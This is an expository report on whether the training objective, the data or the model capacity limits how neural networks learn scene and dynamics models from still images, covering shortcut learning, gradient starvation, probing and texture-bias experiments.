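# Is the loss function or model capacity the bottleneck for learning world models from static images?

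## Losses, data, capacity and what counts as a world model

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of an environment that a system can use to interpret sensor data or predict what will happen next. Researchers disagree about how far a neural network can acquire one from still photographs. Networks trained to label photographs often succeed by matching textures and backgrounds, and many of them seem to learn little about the three-dimensional scene. One explanation is that the training objective is the problem, because labelling does not require knowledge of the scene, and a larger network with the same objective won't acquire that knowledge either. Other explanations are that the problem lies in the photographs, in the network's size or design, or in the fact that the network never acts on anything. The disagreement has practical consequences because each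 explanation implies spending money on something different.

### What a label requires

In a photograph of a wineglass near the edge of a table, the glass looks as if it is about to smash on the floor. Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022) use this scene in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* to illustrate how people see possibilities as well as objects. A viewer also sees roughly how far away the glass is and assumes it has a far side. Psychologists call this filling-in of hidden parts amodal completion. Infinitely many completions would fit any one image, as the review *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* points out, so the viewer must supply extra information. A second review, *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, describes this information as world knowledge absent from the current visual input.

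An image classifier has a much smaller job. For each photograph it outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list, and training adjusts its parameters to lower a single number, the loss. A loss function scores the network's output against a target. The standard one for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

L = −log p(correct label)

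If the network gives "wineglass" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.99 it is 0.01. The formula has no term for the distance to the glass, the shape of its far side or the effect of a nudge. Learning any of these might help the network predict the label, and training would then favour it indirectly. But a network that already reaches 0.99 from the outline of a stem and a patch of tablecloth can barely reduce its loss further. The tablecloth is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but fails when conditions change, such as when the wineglass is on a beach.

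*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* compared five networks trained for object recognition with human perception. None showed the human effects that the study tested in 3D processing, occlusion or depth ordering. ResNet-152 did no better on these tests than ResNet-50, a much shallower network of the same design.

### The loss and the training task

The loss is easily confused with the training task. The task defines what the network must output from a given input, and the loss scores that output against the target. Cross-entropy would work well for learning depth if someone divided distance into bands and labelled every pixel with the correct one. So people who call the loss the bottleneck usually mean the loss and the task together, and want to change the task.

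Human labels are only one source of targets. In self-supervised learning the targets come from the data itself. Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, write out several such tasks, two of which recur throughout the debate. In pixel reconstruction, the network sees an image or video with patches missing and fills in the pixels. The loss is the squared error averaged over the set M of hidden patches:

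L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

In latent prediction the network again sees only part of the image or video, but it predicts a learned representation of the missing part. A second, slowly changing copy of the encoder (the part of the network that turns images into features) computes the target representation from the complete input, and the loss adds up the absolute differences between predicted and target features. This loss need not depend on details such as the weave of the tablecloth, which do affect the loss in pixel reconstruction.

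Multi-view training uses several pictures of one scene taken from different places. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) found that models trained this way matched human accuracy at inferring 3D shape, without any training on the test itself.

### Two senses of "world model"

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes two overlapping uses of the term, one for models that understand the present situation and one for models that predict forward. A sharper division is useful for still pictures. A scene model internally represents the depth, shape and layout behind a picture, while a dynamics model predicts how a scene changes, by itself or under an action.

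In the team's notation, the world at time t is in some state sₜ, here the positions, shapes and weights of the glass and the table. The camera records an observation oₜ, drawn from a distribution O(oₜ | sₜ). An action aₜ, such as a nudge, leads to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A scene model infers sₜ from oₜ, and a dynamics model approximates P.

A photograph is a single draw from O, so it provides direct evidence about the scene model. The glass covers part of the wall, so it stands in front of the wall, and the table's edges converge, so the table recedes. This evidence is plentiful but incomplete, since a doll's-house table photographed from close up can produce the same image as a full-sized one. The photograph provides almost no evidence about P, because it contains no pair of successive states and no action between them. A large collection of photographs does contain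 traces of dynamics (glasses in mid-air, glasses in pieces, hardly any glasses resting on nothing). A network could perhaps work something out from these, but it would have to do so without ever seeing one state turn into the next.

Some authors would not call a scene model a world model. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) requires that a world model "estimate future evolution rather than only encode the present". The Shanghai team also defines world models by state transitions, but holds that understanding should come first and prediction should serve it. Under the strict definition, a network could learn everything about layout that photographs contain and still not be a world model. The loss could therefore be the bottleneck for a scene model while the data are the bottleneck for a dynamics model.

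### Why a network may fail to learn something

Suppose a network trained on a million photographs holds no information about whether glasses fall. The photographs may lack that information, in which case no change of loss or network size will recover it. They may contain it, but extracting it might not lower the loss. The network may also be unable to represent the solution, or training may fail to find a solution that the network could represent.

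"The data" here means the whole training set. A set with thousands of wineglasses photographed from every angle includes many views of the far side that any single photograph leaves out. But whether the network connects these views may depend on whether doing so helps with the training task.

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of networks failing to learn information present in their data. In an artificial environment, a hidden coefficient controlled how strongly each value in a data stream depended on the previous one. No single frame revealed the coefficient, but a simple regression on products of successive frames recovered it with an R² of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Vakalis then trained networks to predict the next token, a small unit of the encoded stream. No readout could recover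 the coefficient from the networks' internal states. Vakalis calculated that knowing the coefficient would have lowered the loss by only about 0.3%.

When Vakalis added the coefficient as an explicit prediction target and kept the model family, data and number of training steps the same, a readout from the internal state reached an R² of 0.78 in one of two runs. So the data had contained the information and the network had been able to hold it. The other run memorised its training episodes, and learned a general rule only after Vakalis gave the new target ten times the weight. Vakalis calls the experiment exploratory and makes no claim about natural images. It does suggest that a model can fail to learn something even when the loss slightly rewards it, which is probably the more realistic situation for photographs, since depth must occasionally help in predicting labels.

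Failures on the network's side are harder to identify. A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, usually estimated from its number of parameters. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) notes that a network of unlimited capacity can in theory approximate any function, so for large networks the question is often which of many adequate solutions training will reach. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

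In their toy example, a network learns to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the stars are also larger. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fit these pictures. A plain fully connected network learned position. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Adding parameters would not have removed the ambiguity, but changing the network's design or moving the shapes around in the pictures would have.

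### Changing one factor at a time

A researcher looking for the bottleneck can therefore vary four factors: the loss (with its task), the data, the capacity and the architecture (how the network's parts connect). Geirhos and colleagues include optimisation in their list and leave out capacity. This report includes capacity because enlarging the network is one of the proposed remedies. Optimisation, which includes the learning rate and the number of updates, is instead one of the conditions to keep constant.

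A test for the bottleneck should change one factor and hold the others fixed. If a scene model appears when only the loss changes, then the old loss was a bottleneck, at least for that data and that network. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* varies architecture and task separately. It compares 19 architectures trained to classify images from ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. It also compares nine networks that share one architecture, ResNet-50, but were trained on different tasks, including identifying rotations and solving jigsaw puzzles.

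Most published comparisons of loss functions also vary the data, model size and training settings. Englert and Dubbelman tabulate the original settings of well-known self-supervised methods. DINOv2, which trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, used 142 million images and a network of 1.1 billion parameters. MAE, a pixel-reconstruction method, used 1.28 million images and 304 million parameters. Resolution, batch size and number of updates also differed. If DINOv2 features turn out to contain more information about depth than MAE features, we cannot tell why from the published models alone.

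CLIP trains a network to match images with their captions. It long outperformed self-supervised methods, which use no captions, as the visual part of systems that answer questions about images. Many people credited the captions, but CLIP had also learned from billions of web images, while its competitors typically had far fewer. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same two billion images. From five billion parameters upwards, the self-supervised models could do better on average. Captions can still affect what a network learns. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), using the same architecture, data and training configuration. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP's features captured more about object categories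 and text, while DINO's captured more about colours and styles.

The confound is more serious for the tasks that matter most to world models, because changing the task usually changes the data too. Predicting depth requires depth measurements, which contain distances that the photographs may not determine, and predicting video requires video. Englert and Dubbelman made the comparison much fairer by drawing all the data from one video collection, giving single frames to image methods and clips to video methods, and using the same encoder, resolution and number of updates (80,000) throughout. The amount of computation still varied between methods. A clip also contains information about motion that a single frame does not, so even here, moving from image tasks to video tasks changes both the task and the information the network can learn from.

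The effect of capacity can also depend on the data. Fan and colleagues found that their caption-free models did not improve with size, from one to three billion parameters, when trained on ImageNet. On web images, larger models did better. The ImageNet results alone would have suggested that capacity was not a constraint. Chance affects results too. In another of Vakalis's experiments, the network learned a given variable well enough to pass the test in 9 of 20 training runs with the same architecture, data and schedule. With only one run per condition, it is easy to mistake luck for an effect.

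### Reading a network's features with frozen probes

All of this presupposes some way to tell whether a network has a scene model. The usual instrument is the frozen probe: researchers hold the network's weights fixed and train a small readout on its features. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, apply one to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Their illustration is a mug on a table with a sofa behind it. They average the features that belong to each object, giving c_A for the mug and c_B for the sofa, take the difference d = c_A − c_B, rescale it, and fit a logistic regression:

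p(A is closer) = σ(w·d + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training changes only the weights w and the offset b. In ordinary photographs, nearer things tend to appear larger and lower in the frame, and a probe could use these cues to predict depth. The training set for rendered scenes therefore included only images where neither size nor position in the frame predicted depth.

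The main limit of probing is that high probe accuracy does not entail that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) makes this point and adds that an expressive probe may simply learn the task itself. When the farther object sat lower in the frame, the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B read the depth order correctly in 99.0% of cases, but the model itself answered correctly in 42.8%, worse than chance. Showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal inside Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on these scenes rose to 71.4%. The same procedure raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%.

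A probe can also mislead by missing information that the model represents. Most probes are linear, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the target may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover well. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), the error of a linear depth probe on Qwen3-VL grew twelvefold between the first and last layers of its language model. A small nonlinear probe on the last layer still recovered depth about as accurately as the linear probe had on the first layer.

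The choice of test images also affects the result. Pramod and colleagues tested whether features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet distinguish stable scenes from unstable ones, meaning scenes that a nudge or a puff of wind would probably change dramatically. A linear probe trained on pictures of objects correctly classified 75% of new pictures from the same set. Probes trained on one kind of scene and tested on another, such as people in precarious positions, scored near chance. The probe most likely relied on incidental signs of instability peculiar to one set of pictures. The features came from the network's final layer, just before the class probabilities, which presumably retains the least information irrelevant to the label, so earlier layers might contain more information about stability.

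Behavioural tests avoid the problem of unused information because they measure what the network does. The best-known test uses images whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape. It is a useful measure of reliance on texture but a weak measure of scene knowledge, since even a flat silhouette has a shape.

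## The case that the loss is the bottleneck

The argument that the loss is at fault usually starts with shortcuts, and Geirhos and colleagues collect many examples. A network that recognises cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach, and may label an empty green hillside as grazing sheep. Another network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could make a reasonable guess from that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

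Geirhos and colleagues trace part of the problem to discriminative learning, which means training a network only to tell classes apart. Such a network can use any feature that separates the classes, and the loss does not penalize it for ignoring the others. If wrinkled grey skin separates elephants from everything else in the training set, the network gains little by combining the skin with the trunk and the legs. Generative classifiers should be less able to ignore features, because they have to account for the whole picture. They write that cross-entropy "encourages DNNs to stop learning once a simple predictor is found". The loss is only one of the four influences they list, but they see little hope in simply collecting more data, because shortcuts rarely disappear as datasets grow.

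They also compare networks to students who learn by rote and do well in multiple-choice exams but badly in essays. They draw a lesson from this about how to test networks. Someone who blames the loss would apply it to training as well, and expect a network to represent more of the scene if its training task can't be done without knowing the scene.

### How much a label can carry

In 2014, an object detector called R-CNN had just shown that training on ImageNet labels first improved detection on Pascal VOC, a separate benchmark. This surprised Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, because the two sets of labels were so different, and he wondered whether the labels had helped or just the extra pictures. He bet his colleague Jitendra Malik a gelato that within a year some method would match R-CNN without any additional human annotation (Efros, 2023, talk slides).

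Efros lost. He had worked on an alternative himself that year. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches cut from the same unlabelled photograph. They argued that doing this well requires recognising objects and their parts.

The bet concerned detection, so it is weak evidence on whether labels teach a network the layout of a scene. Efros is also hard to count among those who blame the loss, because in a short piece for deeplearning.ai's *Interviews & Essays* he stresses the central role of data and of high-capacity models that can use it. Malik later co-wrote the multi-view study by Bonnen and colleagues, which used no class labels to learn 3D shape.

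Information theory gives a more quantitative argument against labels. A label that picks one class out of 1,000 carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, and fewer if some classes are more common than others. All 1.3 million ImageNet labels therefore hold at most about 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. Assigning each pixel of a 224 × 224 picture to one of 1,000 distance bands instead would make the upper limit per picture about 50,000 times higher, although the real figure would be much lower because neighbouring pixels tend to be at similar distances.

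These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The limit applies to the target, but the network's features also depend on the images, which contain far more information. A target with more bits may also spend many of them on irrelevant detail, such as the weave of a tablecloth in pixel reconstruction.

### How learning slows once a shortcut works

The mechanism is easiest to see with two classes. Code the correct class of a picture as y = +1 or y = −1, and let f(x) be the network's output for picture x. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. Cross-entropy then becomes

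L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

and its gradient with respect to the margin is

dL/dm = −1/(1 + e^m)

The size of this gradient determines how strongly a picture affects the network's weights during training. Before training, the margin is near 0 and the gradient's size is about 0.5. At a margin of 4, the network gives the correct class a probability of 98.2%, and the gradient has shrunk to 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of its initial size.

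This reduction applies to every feature in the picture. Suppose the tablecloth alone has brought most of the wineglass pictures to a margin of 4. The glass's outline, shading and position on the table may all predict the label too, but these pictures now provide very little gradient for learning them. Pictures in which the tablecloth predicts the wrong label still provide a large gradient, but there may be only a few.

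*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrated it with points arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then learned a boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate and ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curve.

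Their formal definition compares the end points of training. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the data and zⱼ* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength. The proof covers two classes and extremely wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their parameters. They also propose a remedy, which is to replace weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. Very confident answers then become expensive, and in the crescent example the curved boundary returned.

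### Why the better feature may never catch up

Longer training may not be enough for the model to learn the reliable feature, even though a gradient of 0.018 is not zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this may be true even when that feature predicts every training label perfectly.

The argument concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. If one linear classifier can separate the training data, usually many can. Gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

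A small example shows why small weights can favour a shortcut. Take 100 pictures, some with wineglasses and some without:

- The outline of the object is a stable feature of size 1 and always indicates the correct class.
- The tablecloth is a shortcut of size 5 and indicates the correct class in 95 pictures.
- Each picture also has a quirk of its own, such as a particular pattern of reflections, which lies in a separate direction and has length 10.

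Call the weight on the outline a, the weight on the tablecloth b, and the weight on picture i's quirk cᵢ, counted as positive when it favours the correct class. The max-margin classifier minimises a² + b² + Σcᵢ² subject to

a + 5b + 10cᵢ ≥ 1 for the 95 ordinary pictures

a − 5b + 10cᵢ ≥ 1 for the 5 exceptions

The solution is a ≈ 0.181 and b ≈ 0.142, with cᵢ ≈ 0.011 for ordinary pictures and 0.153 for exceptions. The margins are made up as follows.

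| Picture | Outline | Tablecloth | Quirk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training picture | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Exception in the training set | 0.18 | −0.71 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| New picture where outline and tablecloth disagree | 0.18 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.53 |

The classifier gets all 100 training pictures right, including the exceptions, which it has effectively memorised. A new picture has a new quirk that the classifier has no learned weight for, so the classifier relies on the tablecloth and gets the answer wrong.

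Using the outline alone would have worked on every picture, but would have required a weight of 1, giving a sum of squares of 1. The mixed solution has a sum of only 0.18, because a weight on the tablecloth produces five times as much margin as the same weight on the outline, and memorising five exceptions adds little to the sum.

Without the quirks, the classifier could not fit the exceptions and would have to rely on the outline alone. The result also depends on the number of pictures. With 1,000 pictures, 50 of them exceptions, and all else equal, the outline would contribute 0.66 and the tablecloth 0.31, so the classifier would get the conflicting picture right. This is because the burden of memorising 50 exceptions would outweigh the benefit of the shortcut. The same loss can therefore lead to a right or wrong answer on the conflicting picture, depending on the data.

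Puli and colleagues prove a more general version. For large enough training sets, the max-margin classifier very probably depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the noise has enough dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. They also trained a classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 simulated examples, in which the shortcut was right about 90% of the time. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser was not stuck. The classifier also had fewer weights than examples, so an excess of parameters did not cause the failure.

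They propose changing the loss so that it starts to rise again once a margin passes some threshold. This pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear setting, with fewer features than examples, only a classifier that relies entirely on the stable feature can achieve equal margins. (The 100-picture example has 102 weights, and all its training margins are already equal, so equal margins would not be enough to rescue it.)

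One of Puli and colleagues' losses uses the same penalty on outputs as Pezeshki and colleagues, but the two teams disagree about why it works. Puli and colleagues point out that the penalty still helps on their simple linear data, which violate an assumption in the starvation proof.

They also tested the new losses on photographs. In the Waterbirds collection, the network must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 70.8%. The four modified losses raised it to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On a hair-colour task with celebrity faces, the corresponding accuracy rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These figures are averages of only two runs. On the face task, changing the learning rate and weight decay under ordinary cross-entropy shifted this accuracy by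 more than 20 points, so training settings mattered at least as much as the loss.

The gap between this evidence and the claim about world models is wider. A network that classifies birds by their bodies has avoided a shortcut, but its task still doesn't require it to represent how far away the bird is. The max-margin argument gives a reason to replace the cross-entropy formula, but the case for a scene model depends more on replacing the task. The new task could also introduce shortcuts, as tasks with 3D targets do.

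### Easy features and large networks

Real networks are not linear, and their design partly determines which features they extract easily. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two features, varied both properties, and measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

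When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. In one setting, the more predictive feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times stronger. Networks relied on the shortcut too much, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones.

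Another version of the test used pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours each gave evidence about the class. ResNet-18, a small standard image network, relied more on the colour of the larger object, even in cases where the smaller object's colour was the better predictor of the class. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

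These results fit the general complaint about labels, that a network may make little use of a better feature if an easy one predicts the label well enough. They fit less well with blaming cross-entropy specifically. Linear networks showed relatively little bias on the same data, while adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. The team's theoretical explanation also attributes the bias to the network's nonlinear design and does not depend on cross-entropy.

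The result for linear networks also seems to conflict with the 100-picture example, probably because Hermann and colleagues built their inputs from the two features alone, without quirks that a linear classifier could use to memorise exceptions.

The finding about depth counts against the idea that a larger network will solve the problem, as does ResNet-152's failure to improve on ResNet-50 in the perception tests described earlier. A better-known argument against capacity as the bottleneck comes from a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones. Ordinary networks could still fit the training data almost perfectly. They had to memorise the labels to do so, because random labels have no relation to what the pictures show. If a network has enough parameters for that, a shortage of parameters can hardly explain why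 it learns a shortcut when trained on the real labels.

This is good evidence that capacity does not limit the fit to the training labels. It is weaker evidence about scene models, because working out the shape of an unfamiliar object is a different task from memorising answers for known pictures, and might need more layers or a different design. Vakalis's experiment with the hidden coefficient is more relevant to the argument, but it used artificial data.

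### Can labels reveal the hidden variables?

The case so far rests on ways training can go wrong. Theorists have also studied when it succeeds, meaning when a network recovers the hidden variables that generated its data, such as the positions and shapes of objects in a photograph. Without further assumptions, recovery is impossible because infinitely many scrambled versions of the variables fit the observations equally well.

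*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the claim that the loss is the bottleneck. It proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained only to classify will represent all the hidden variables in a form that a linear readout could recover.

In their model, each picture has a hidden state z, a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has a centre v_c on the same sphere, and its pictures scatter around that centre with probability

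p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩)

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and a larger κ packs the pictures more tightly around the centre. A function g turns each hidden state z into a picture x = g(z), and different states always produce different pictures.

If all classes are equally common, the log-odds between two classes c and k for a given picture are

log p(c | x) − log p(k | x) = κ⟨v_c − v_k, z⟩

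which is linear in z. The network computes its own log-odds from its features f(x) and a weight vector w for each class, as β⟨w_c − w_k, f(x)⟩, where β is a scale factor. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the network's probabilities are exactly right, so at that point the two expressions must be equal for every pair of classes. If the class centres differ in enough directions, these equations determine z as a linear function of f(x).

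The information therefore comes from the exact probabilities, including the small ones that the network gives to wrong classes. A picture that is 90% likely to show a wineglass and 9% likely to show a vase has a different hidden state from one where the 9% is for a candlestick. This also weakens the argument from bits, because in simulations with only 10 classes, where a label carries at most 3.3 bits, a linear readout still recovered five hidden variables with an R² of 0.975.

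Other simulations were less favourable. With 100 classes, R² fell from 0.998 for 5 hidden variables to 0.821 for 20, and a real scene has many more than 20. R² also fell, to 0.655, when the pictures of each class lay very close to the class centre (κ = 50).

Reizinger and colleagues also trained classifiers on simple image collections with known hidden variables. In one set of rendered objects, an object's true horizontal angle had a correlation of 0.04 with a linear prediction from the raw pixels and 0.93 with one from the features of a convolutional network. So a network trained on labels can retain a good deal of information about viewpoint. The comparison did not include an untrained network, so some of the improvement may come from the convolutional design rather than the training. For real photographs, they used two networks trained on ImageNet to predict properties that human annotators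 had marked. Accuracy was significantly above chance in most cases, though some properties, such as brightness, could also be predicted from untrained networks or raw pixels. They acknowledge that these properties are probably not the true hidden variables.

Photographs with class labels depart from the theorem's conditions in several ways. Different scenes can produce the same photograph, as with the doll's-house table, so no function of the picture can recover everything about the scene. Reizinger and colleagues add that an object's orientation has a different geometry from the sphere they assume.

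The requirement that class centres differ in enough directions matters particularly for depth. If wineglasses and vases appear at the same range of distances, knowing the distance does not help to tell them apart. Mountains are usually farther away than wineglasses, so labels provide some evidence about distance. But the theorem offers no guarantee for a hidden variable whose distribution is the same in every class. This makes precise the complaint that predicting the labels doesn't require knowledge of the scene.

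The theorem also requires classes that overlap, but most photographs of a wineglass leave little doubt about the label. Puli and colleagues assume the opposite extreme, in which one feature fully determines the label. The best probabilities are then 0 and 1, which don't indicate where a picture lies within its class, and training can keep lowering the loss by making the model more confident. ImageNet has some ambiguous pictures, but its labels are probably closer to this extreme than to broadly overlapping classes.

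In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) reach a less optimistic result about learning from one task. They represent both the hidden variables and the data as strings of +1s and −1s, and again assume that the data determine the hidden variables. Any function of such variables can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product, so z₁z₂ + z₃ has degree 2. They model the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions by assuming that the learner prefers solutions with a low total degree.

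A learner can then solve a task h directly from the data, or it can first compute a representation Φ of the hidden variables and then apply a second function g to it. The complexity of the second route is deg(Φ) + deg(g). For a single task, they prove that the simplest direct solution is never more complex than this. So the preference for simplicity provides no reason to recover the hidden variables, even though the network could do so.

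With many tasks, the learner can compute Φ once and reuse it. If there are d hidden variables, the shared representation is guaranteed to be simpler overall once it reduces the total complexity across all tasks by more than d². The choice of tasks also matters. If the tasks are random functions of the hidden variables, every scrambled version of those variables does equally well on average. If simple functions are more common than they would be by chance, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers the true variables, apart from their order and signs.

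A classifier with 1,000 classes arguably already performs 1,000 tasks, each detecting one kind of object. If knowing the hidden variables reduced the degree of each task by one, the total reduction of 1,000 would guarantee a shared representation of up to 31 binary variables, since 31² = 961. That is very few for a scene, but larger reductions would raise the limit, and the representation might still emerge without the guarantee.

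The kind of task is a bigger obstacle. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of tasks drawn from all functions of the hidden variables, with some chance of drawing a task whose answer is one of those variables. Zhang and colleagues suspect this last condition is often unnecessary. But class labels only identify objects, and don't indicate how far away an object is or which of two surfaces is in front.

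The two theories agree more than their main results suggest. In the model of Reizinger and colleagues, each comparison between two classes gives a linear function of the hidden variables, so one classification problem effectively contains many simple tasks that together cover every variable. Ordinary labels do not cover depth and layout in this way. A different training task could, but Zhang and colleagues also prove that some network designs fail to recover the hidden variables even with suitable tasks, because functions that are simple in terms of those variables are not simple for the network.

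## The case that the training pictures are the bottleneck

The data was part of the problem in the 100-picture example, since the same loss led to the right answer with 1,000 pictures. People who see the training pictures as the bottleneck think that real networks similarly learn texture because it predicts the label in the pictures they get. A stronger version of this view is that still photographs lack the information that would make shape and depth worth learning.

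### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018), which compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Both recognised almost all of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, but the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes or bare edges of the same objects. Silhouettes look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, though, so the networks may have failed because the images were unfamiliar.

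The team therefore made images that look fairly natural but have conflicting shape and texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the object photographs with 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin. This produced 1,280 images in 16 categories. Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The nine experiments involved 97 observers and 48,560 trials in total.

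Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

One possible reason is that a network hardly needs to recognise whole shapes to classify ImageNet pictures. BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that can only combine evidence from small patches. A BagNet with patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of a cat, still had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

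To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label. In the resulting collection, Stylized-ImageNet, local texture carries little information about the class. The BagNet's accuracy fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on these pictures, while ResNet-50 still reached 79.0%. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The images used to measure shape bias came from a different style-transfer method, so the rise was not just an effect of training on one program's output.

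Almost nothing changed except the pictures, since the labels, task and architecture stayed the same. But a repainted photograph contains no more information about shape than the original. The original photographs just offered an easier way than shape to predict the label. Someone who blames the loss can therefore accept the result and argue that cross-entropy favoured the easiest useful feature both times.

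A network trained only on the repainted pictures gave the correct top-ranked label for 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both the repainted and ordinary pictures and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised this to 76.7%, and raised the score for detecting objects on Pascal VOC from 70.7 to 75.1.

### Crops, colours and noise

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) looked for more natural ways to change the training pictures than repainting photographs in the style of artworks. They first tested whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn, using figures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data to do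 so. This suggests that the architecture alone does not cause texture bias.

A more likely cause was cropping. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small piece of a cat photograph may show only fur, but its label is still "cat". Using the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. The team then went back to random crops and made a series of cumulative changes.

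| Change to training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distort the colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Add blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Keep at least 64% of each photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Apply the distortions more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Train three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Changing the training task had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained with labels had a shape bias of 21.9%, and one trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%. SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one photograph, gave 37.0%, but its alterations include colour distortion and blur. When Hermann and colleagues used the same alterations in training with labels, shape bias rose to 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage probably came from its altered pictures.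 Architecture had little effect in their most direct comparison, where replacing convolution with attention (which lets the network weight nearby positions according to their content) changed shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

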